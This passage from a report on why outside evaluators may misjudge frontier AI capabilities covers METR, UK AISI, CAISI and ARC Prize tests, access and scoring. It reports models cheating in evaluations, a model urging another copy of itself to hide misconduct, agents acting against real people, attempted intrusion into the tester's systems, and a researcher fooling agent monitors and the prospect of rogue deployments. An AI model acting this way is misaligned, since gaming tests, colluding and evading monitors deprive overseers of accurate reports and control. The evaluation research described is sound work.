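where β is again the steepness of the curve. Take a hypothetical model that attempts only 16-hour tasks. It solves 40% of them honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the remaining 30%. Suppose that β is 0.5, which makes the exponent 2. If cheating counts as failure, *p* is 40% and the horizon is about 7 hours. If the tester leaves out the cheating runs, *p* is 40/70, or 57%, and the horizon is about 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, *p* is 70% and the horizon is about 87 hours. METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but the sensitivity is similar. When the curve is fairly flat, a moderate change in the success rate on long tasks moves the horizon a long way.

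Each way of scoring could be wrong. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when it may have just taken the quickest route to a high score. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug that may not exist in real work. Leaving the runs out removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks, which is why that estimate had such a wide confidence interval.

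Whether to leave out cheating runs or count them as failures depends on when the model cheats. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of those runs would have failed anyway, and leaving them out makes the model look too capable. If it cheats whenever it notices a shortcut, counting those runs as failures makes it look less capable than it is. The model's raw reasoning could help distinguish these cases, for instance by showing that it had tried and abandoned an honest approach. But in many runs the model may never have tried an honest approach, and then its reasoning can't show whether one would have worked.

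Testing the railfree version couldn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without cheating, because refusals were not the problem. To find that out, METR would have had to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. It might also have reduced the cheating by rewording its instructions, since it believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. Both remedies would have taken time, but neither required deeper access to the model.

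This was the largest uncertainty in any of METR's reports, and the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. Neither the access gap nor the expertise gap explains most of it, because OpenAI's staff would have faced the same choice if they had run the same tasks. OpenAI did have other evidence, including the benchmark scores that helped METR conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

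The extra information was more useful for judging the model's behaviour. OpenAI shared internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. This reassurance is fairly weak, because a model that hid its misconduct well would produce fewer incidents to report. METR made the same point about future models, and added that a traditional test before release can't check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

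### Scores that are too high

Cheating is one of several reasons a test can overestimate a model. Another is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most work is messier. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that agents able to solve many hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR also found that experienced open-source developers got little or no productivity benefit from AI tools in early 2025, even though models already had time horizons of about an hour.

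The human completion times used to calculate the time horizon probably make models look better too. The people METR pays are skilled, but they are new to each task, and someone who knew the code would finish sooner. If an experienced employee needed only a third as long, a three-hour horizon would correspond to one hour of that employee's work.

For these reasons, METR treated its time horizons in 2025 as rough upper bounds on what agents could do in real settings. The same figure can also be a lower bound on what the model could score with better elicitation. For example, a new scaffold might raise GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from under three hours to five, but the model might still be unable to do five-hour jobs in a company.

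Evaluators also need to update their allowance for real-world difficulty regularly. By spring 2026, METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies and could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They remained much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An evaluator who still applied the large discount that suited the agents of early 2025 could easily underestimate newer agents on easily checked work.

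### From testing models to assessing companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the companies' use of AI agents rather than a single product before its release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. This was METR's deepest access before its work at Anthropic that autumn.

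METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Even a skilled evaluator could not have obtained some of the evidence through an API. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent has to do much of its planning in text that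 a monitor can read, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors in this way.

That argument holds only if the models can't plan at length without writing the plan down. The companies gave METR details of the models' architecture, which showed that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning outside its chain of thought. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR tested performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, but these tests alone could not have ruled out an ability that METR had failed to elicit.

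METR says it could set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed because its analysis was broad and its access was deep. It made this claim in a progress report for its supporters, so it had a reason to stress the project's success. The example of the architecture still supports the claim. But the limit concerned what agents could get away with inside a company, and METR did not report that deeper access had raised the models' scores on particular tasks.

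In the following months, METR continued to rely more on information from developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the model that Anthropic had kept from the UK AI Security Institute, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and background knowledge of earlier models. METR had API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days and complemented this evidence with a small set of its own tests.

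One of these tests was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In another, Sunlight, the agent had to do open-ended research and write a report. Tasks like these can be harder to grade than a fixed list of programming problems, but agents are less likely to reach the maximum score, because even a strong result leaves room to train the model faster or write a better report.

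METR (2026) again had 10 business days when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, half of what Charnock and colleagues treat as the minimum, and it used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers, that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with these findings.

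This agreement is weaker support than it would have been in 2024, because METR's own tests had become a smaller part of the evidence. An evaluator that depends heavily on the developer's scores and interviews will tend to reach the developer's conclusion, whether or not it is right. Information from Anthropic makes METR less likely to miss an ability that Anthropic knows about, but helps much less with abilities that Anthropic has also missed. An evaluator's own tests are the main protection against missing those.

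### What METR could publish

METR's publication terms have changed along with its access. OpenAI had to review and approve the text of METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that these removals did not affect METR's conclusions.

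The redactions limit what other people can learn from the report. Without the wording of an assurance, a reader can't tell how much it ruled out. Methods for getting the best performance from models are also among the secrets developers most want to keep. If METR learned that OpenAI had a technique that raised scores by ten points, it might be unable to publish that, even though it would be some of the best evidence about whether developers have an advantage in access or expertise.

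In the pilot with four companies, METR kept the right to publish its industry-wide report without their approval. In exchange, it let companies withdraw silently at any time before they had approved the release of any of their non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. It also let companies redact or anonymise that information, and flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

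METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable for an organisation with no legal right to access, but they make the report less useful for learning which developers' models outsiders are most likely to underestimate.

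For its shorter evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summaries under unpaid agreements that let Anthropic review and edit them. METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system cards, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

The record of time horizons is also selective. METR publishes an estimate only when the model is public and METR can defend the estimate. In mid-2026, it had published none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and can't cover every model, but publishing only defensible estimates could also exclude the models that are hardest to measure, which may be the ones that testers underestimate most.

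Even a complete record would not isolate the effect of access, because each new form of access came with a more capable model, and METR often changed its tasks and scaffolds too. When METR's staff judge that a failure is spurious, or that a model is probably not sandbagging, no second team checks the judgement. The reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol mention benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, but they don't say what scores OpenAI's staff would have obtained with the models on METR's own tasks.

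The o1-preview test comes closest to a controlled comparison because METR tested the same model before and after four days of work, although it had no comparison with the developer's staff. For Claude Mythos 5.2, two METR assessments of the same early snapshot can be compared. In September 2026, with API access and some information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. When METR published these observations in November, it referred readers to its newer assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which drew on much more internal information.

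## Reports by government institutes

METR relies on developers' goodwill for its access. A government institute has public money, staff with security clearances and state backing, so one might expect it to get deeper access and miss fewer capabilities.

The UK's AISI is the government institute best placed to evaluate AI capabilities. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, and it recruits from AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies. Its American counterpart has a far smaller budget. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

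AISI has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit, obtained OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the training of GPT-5. AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. The pay cap probably makes it harder to hire people who know how to get the most out of the newest models. AISI still has some skilled staff, since its red team took only about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

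Official status helps government institutes most by giving them access to experts on threats. When US AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whom a private tester could not easily have called on, read the transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were. But official status also brings secrecy. UK AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods, so outsiders can't tell whether its unpublished tests reveal more of a model's capabilities than its published ones.

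### The joint tests of late 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. They began with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested before Anthropic released it on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) came out four weeks after the release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had in fact run "separate but complementary tests", which covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards.

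In December the institutes reported on o1, this time without the safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the model in a simple ReAct agent that could run commands and Python code, edit files and, for hacking tasks, reverse-engineer compiled programs. Staff ran the agent on practice tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts and environments. They then ran the full set of tests and found remaining problems, so they went back to the practice tasks before running the full set again.

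The upgraded Claude was one of the comparison models, so the same report has figures for both. The hacking scores below count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The other scores are averages over single attempts.

| Test | o1 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
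| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models (100% = best human result) | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: machine learning | 2% | 2% |

The report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary and 36% in the main text.

In most of the rows, o1 appears no better than Claude, but OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff had to add simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. The institutes thought that a version better optimised for tools might score higher on many of the tests.

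The detailed results fit that explanation. On the UK's short software and reasoning tasks, o1 succeeded in 55% of single attempts and its predecessor, o1-preview, in 60%. With repeated attempts the order reversed, to 84% for o1 and 80% for o1-preview. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a model that can do the tasks and keeps tripping over the interface would produce this pattern. The largest drop came in a set of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, where o1 succeeded in 24% of single attempts and o1-preview in 73%. (o1 may simply have been worse at noticing a broken tool.)

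The institutes' own choices also held scores down. The US institute stopped each hacking attempt after 100 messages, although o1 was still solving new challenges after the other models had mostly levelled off. Both institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The UK institute tried only one type of agent on the hacking tasks and did not adapt it to individual tasks. It knew that better agents might exist, and had launched a bounty for new agent scaffolds that November.

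On 33 biology questions about planning complex DNA cloning work, o1 scored below human experts when it answered once, but matched them when the American team took the most common of 20 answers. Because of the cost, the team did not try this on a larger set of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did its own biology assessment but did not publish the findings.

US AISI and UK AISI called their results preliminary and partial. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities in the time available, and that more elicitation and manual probing would reveal more. OpenAI controlled the length of the tests and the state of the model. With longer access, the institutes could have tried more agents if they also had the money and staff.

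### The UK institute's elicitation protocol

In July 2025, seven months after the o1 report, AISI described a standard procedure for elicitation experiments that it had introduced across its teams. The procedure is a checklist, but it can also be read as a sequence.

1. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study.
2. They vary the set-up. They can use prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up the task, add tools, generate several answers and keep the best, change the scaffold, or have several copies of the model criticise one another.
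3. They look for egregious failures and fix them, and check that the model uses its tools properly.
4. They keep trying prompting techniques until they have exhausted the ones that could help.
5. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

None of the example techniques AISI lists requires fine-tuning or access to the model's internals. A team could therefore follow the whole checklist through an ordinary API and still miss capabilities that only fine-tuning would reveal.

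UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines transcripts of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. It reports refusals and faults in tool use that a pass rate alone would not have shown.

AISI's protocol also warns against "data leakage", which METR avoids by scoring models on a separate set of tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain and the United States, explains how to prevent it and refers to AISI's protocol for more detail. It recommends that testers divide the tasks into three groups with no overlap: two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guidance calls tuning on the final tasks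 one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This separation makes the score less precise. If a model solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, the standard error is about

√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1))

o1 scored 45% on 40 hacking challenges, which gives a standard error of 8 percentage points. If the American team had kept only ten of the challenges for scoring, the standard error would have been about 17 points, too large to distinguish o1 from any of the models it was compared with. In its guidance, the network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. Testers with enough staff can also write separate practice tasks, as the British team did for its hacking tests of o1.

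The network also advises testers to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. This should catch many faulty set-ups. For an unreleased model, the check works only if the developer shares its scores. A tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until the results match the developer's also loses some independence.

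AISI's published summary contains no numerical rule for when elicitation is sufficient. Researchers have to judge when they have run out of promising ideas, and the institute says that the more intuitive parts of elicitation are still evolving. Nobody else seems to have a firm rule either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there is always some way to improve a score. It discusses requiring testers to put in more effort than a likely attacker would, weighted by the quality of the work, but describes this as probably too conservative and leaves the question open.

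According to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the institute's software stops repeating a test once the uncertainty around the score is small enough or has stopped shrinking, but requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. In trials on public maths, science and writing tests, this cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The money saved could go to elicitation, but the method can't detect a bad prompt.

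### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Six days later, UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The post does not state how long the testing lasted or whether any safeguards were active.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on two simulated networks and on hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty. It allowed 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder puzzles and 100 million for the networks. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model had solved any expert-level puzzle before April 2025.

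It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to improve further with more. The score was therefore a lower bound, even though the institute was well funded and used a large budget.

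Mythos Preview did not complete the other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading this as a weakness in industrial hacking, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The warning was sensible. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

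These later results don't show that AISI had under-elicited the first checkpoint, because the model had changed. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be due to chance. Success on a network that no model had completed before is better evidence of progress. Still, even if AISI had tested the first checkpoint well, anyone who relied on the April results to judge the model in May would have underestimated it.

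UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview could also overstate the danger to a well-run company, because the test networks were undefended. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. To find out, AISI needed networks with defences, which it planned to build. More tokens or deeper access to the model would not have answered the question.

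AISI has found it hard to predict how difficult its tasks need to be. In November 2025 it estimated that AI models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

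### Access in other tests of 2026

AISI's access in 2026 varied from model to model, even when the models came from the same company.

| Model and date | Access or conditions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | No full access to reasoning | Second model to complete a simulated network attack |
| Kimi K3, July, with the US centre | Safeguards off on the closed models used for comparison | Behind the leading closed American models in hacking |
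| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Cyber classifiers off, open internet | AISI stopped the tests after agents acted against real people |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Access before release | More unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because the developers treat it as a trusted testing partner. This prevents the blocked prompts that spoiled some independent tests of Claude Fable 5, and so removes one large source of underestimation. The access depends on this relationship rather than on law, and private testers can have it too. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards.

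AISI's access to models' reasoning improved during the year. It did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, but by July it could quote the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. The September finding about GPT-6 Astra concerns the model's conduct and provides little evidence of how much of the model's ability AISI could elicit.

### Cheating and high scores

In July 2026, UK AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it in the institute's hacking tests. The report counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or falls outside the scope of the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Typical examples were searching the internet for the answer and attacking the computer that ran the test instead of the intended target.

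AISI had a language model review the runs for cheating, then refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had already found. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. The true rates could be higher, because the monitor misses some cases.

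GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. If all 67 attempts had worked, nobody had noticed, and the model would otherwise have failed those runs, a reported success rate of, for example, 60% would have been about 46% without cheating.

The actual inflation from cheating is probably much smaller. AISI says staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, they have missed no successful cheating. It can't rule out cheating that its reviewers failed to recognise. A high score is more suspect when the tester has not read the transcripts. CAISI, the American centre, also found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and built software to search its old transcripts for cases.

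Deeper access helps less with detecting cheating than one might expect. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The record of actions was essential, and any tester who runs an agent has it.

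Cheating by models can also contribute to underestimates, because staff who spend days checking transcripts for it have less time to improve the set-up before the developer's fixed deadline. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. If AISI hadn't noticed the misconfiguration, it could have recorded the model's failure as a lack of ability.

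### Limits set by the institutes and by developers

Some of the shortfall comes from the institutes and their governments. The British government set AISI's pay cap, staff numbers and secrecy, and the American government gave its centre a small budget. Faulty tasks and undefended networks would have distorted the results regardless of the access developers gave. In 2024, only two of the UK's 47 hacking tasks reached expert level, and none represented state-level skills.

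In an April 2026 experiment, an open-source agent running inside one of AISI's sandboxes worked out the institute's name, despite measures to prevent this. Clues to the evaluator's identity could make models more likely to recognise a test.

Money seems to have become less of a constraint for AISI. Its budget per task was much less than the cost of human labour in 2024, but in 2026 it was 100 million tokens per attempt. A general lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation for low scores, because AISI's red team has succeeded in breaking safeguards, although that is only one part of elicitation.

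Developers decide how long government institutes can test a model, whether the checkpoint they receive works properly, how much of its reasoning they can read, and what they learn about its training. Public funding can't buy any of these for an unreleased model. Developers can also refuse an institute access altogether, even when they grant it to a nonprofit. In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, while METR, a nonprofit, had 10 business days with the model.

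## The same model tested by different parties

Most evaluation reports describe one tester working under one set of conditions, so readers can't tell what results another tester would have got with the same model. For some models, though, several parties have published results, or one party has tested the model with different software. Because the model stays the same, any difference in scores must come from the testers, their set-ups, their tasks or chance.

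### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune it, remove its refusals, read its activations and run it for as long as they like. If restricted access were the main cause of underestimation, outsiders should be able to measure close to the full ability of these "open-weight" models. But the evaluators who published tests of them used little of this access.

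METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* covers a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. METR used a copy hosted on another company's servers. DeepSeek had not specified how its own version handled tool calls, so METR told the model to write its commands in marked blocks of code. V3 did poorly in METR's basic scaffold, which had worked well for most frontier models, and significantly better in another scaffold, Triframe. V3 sometimes repeated the same failed action many times, and METR suspected that DeepSeek had not trained it to work as an agent.

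METR estimated that DeepSeek-V3 could do tasks that took experts about half an hour. It had done only basic elicitation and had spent less time on V3 than on other models. METR speculated at one point that fine-tuning V3 to act as an agent would not significantly change the results, but at another that basic training of this kind could significantly increase V3's abilities. The weights were public, so METR could have tried the fine-tuning without DeepSeek's permission, though it would have needed the hardware and staff time.

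In June 2025, METR reported on six DeepSeek and Qwen models, including V3 again. It spent about one workday on elicitation for each model and gave each one eight attempts at 131 tasks. The best, an updated DeepSeek-R1, had a time horizon of 31 minutes (confidence interval 13 to 64 minutes). METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024.

One day of effort might have been too little for some of these models. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found the original R1, a reasoning model, only marginally better than V3. OpenAI's o1-preview also looked weak until METR spent four days working on its scaffold. It is not known whether four days would have helped R1 as much.

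Small differences in elicitation can look like months of progress. Suppose that the time horizon of the best models doubles every six months, and that testers measure only two thirds of an open model's true horizon. The model will then seem further behind than it is by

6 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 3.5 months

METR had spent more time on some of the earlier models in its comparison, so it may have overstated how far DeepSeek was behind.

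Public weights also don't guarantee reliable service. METR thought Qwen2.5-72B was the only one of the six models that might benefit substantially from a larger token budget, but the interface METR was using was too unreliable for longer runs. An evaluator with enough hardware could have run the model on its own machines, so the obstacle was a shortage of resources.

The UK's AISI tested newer open models more extensively but also left its set-up untuned. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI wrote that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not looked for prompts or other improvements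 that suited them. The size of the underestimate is AISI's judgement, since it had no results from a tuned set-up to compare.

AISI checked whether its budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt had distorted the comparison. It repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per attempt and its full set of 96 tasks. The larger budget raised scores, but each open model still matched the same closed models, so the estimated lag did not change.

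Comparing models at equal token budgets can still understate the danger from cheap ones. At listed prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro's average attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the best of 70 attempts might get that far.

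For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre, CAISI, went further by downloading the model and running it on its own servers. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published results to check that nothing was broken. It then ran its agent tests with a simple ReAct agent and a fixed token budget. It did not fine-tune the model for any task or remove its refusals, although it noted that anyone with the weights can remove them.

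Leaving the refusals in probably made little difference to the hacking results, because GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. It could matter more in biology. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions but recorded only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't show how much a version without refusals could help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

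CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Their agreement makes a serious fault in either set-up less likely. But neither tuned the model, so both could have missed the same abilities.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, after the model's release but before its weights were available. The way the model was hosted allowed the institutes to run only a few of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 exploit-writing tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Waiting for the weights could have allowed a fuller test.

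These cases show that access to a model doesn't by itself lead to full elicitation. The evaluators mostly chose not to attempt it, so the cases don't show that outsiders lack the skill. CAISI gives every model the same agent and budget so that it can compare them, and tuning each one separately would take time and make the comparison harder to interpret. The evaluators also lacked some of the developers' information. METR, for example, didn't have DeepSeek's knowledge of how V3 handled tool calls. So even an evaluator with the weights has less access than the developer.

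The omission is most serious for open models, because a determined misuser can fine-tune them. An evaluator who tests an open model only with a basic agent has done less to elicit its capabilities than a misuser could.

### Developers' figures and the American centre's

Comparing an outsider's results with the developer's can mislead readers about how much the outsider missed. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind.

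The two estimates come mostly from different tests. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI had committed beforehand to a list of tests, some of which are not public. On public science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which an agent rewrites programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

A poor fit between V4 Pro and CAISI's simple agent seems to explain less of the disagreement than DeepSeek's choice of tests, or training that favoured public tests. CAISI used the same type of agent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and V4 Pro scored only five points below Opus 4.6. This isn't conclusive, because SWE-bench Verified may be too easy to separate the best models. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of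 differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

CAISI combines its results with a formula from exam design. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI rescales θ so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three quarters of the time.

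The formula has no separate term for the set-up, so θ includes the effects of the agent and the token budget. If a better set-up doubled V4 Pro's odds of success on every task, its score would rise by

400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120 points

which is more than half of the distance to Opus 4.6. A better set-up might help Opus 4.6 as well, so the real difference could shrink by less, or even grow.

CAISI measured how much one piece of information from the developer affected GLM-5.2's scores. Z.ai publishes a prompt for maths questions that instructs the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without this prompt, scores on CAISI's maths tests were 5–10% lower. A tester can copy the prompt without any skill in writing prompts, but one who didn't know about it would have underestimated the model despite having the weights.

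### Two settings that tripled a score

The clearest example of a set-up hiding a model's ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran every model in the same minimal harness (or scaffold). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

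OpenAI's staff read some of the model's attempts and at first agreed with ARC Prize that it didn't look very bright. Then they noticed that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

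OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its products summarise a conversation when it gets too long. When the staff switched on both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to repeat its earlier thinking.

ARC Prize later began to report results for both kinds of set-up. The adapted set-up uses each developer's features for managing a model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's autumn model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for two later models.

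| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's own test, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard set-up also exaggerated the difference between models. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in that set-up, but by only 2.5 points when each used its own developer's features. The gap narrowed partly because scores can't exceed 100%.

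A larger budget would not have solved the problem. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The most expensive run on the standard set-up cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while every run on the adapted set-up cost less than $24,000 and scored at least 96.7%. At low effort, the model scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% on the adapted one.

Finding the cause took some skill, because someone had to read the attempts closely instead of accepting that the model was weak. ARC Prize had also analysed the failures of an earlier OpenAI model, which prompted OpenAI to do its own analysis. OpenAI's staff had an advantage because they knew how the company had trained the model and how its products ran it. But both settings were already available to any customer, and OpenAI could explain them in a few paragraphs. ARC Prize then measured a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra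 without being able to read the reasoning that the adapted set-up preserved. Most of the difference therefore came from information that a developer could share and that an evaluator with black-box access could use. OpenAI gave METR the same kind of help with its set-up guide for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI writes that this was not the first time a public test had given its models low scores because a generic harness discarded their reasoning. Testers could avoid such mistakes if every developer published a short list of recommended settings with each model. The list would have to cover new features, because a harness that suited last year's models may lack something this year's models need.

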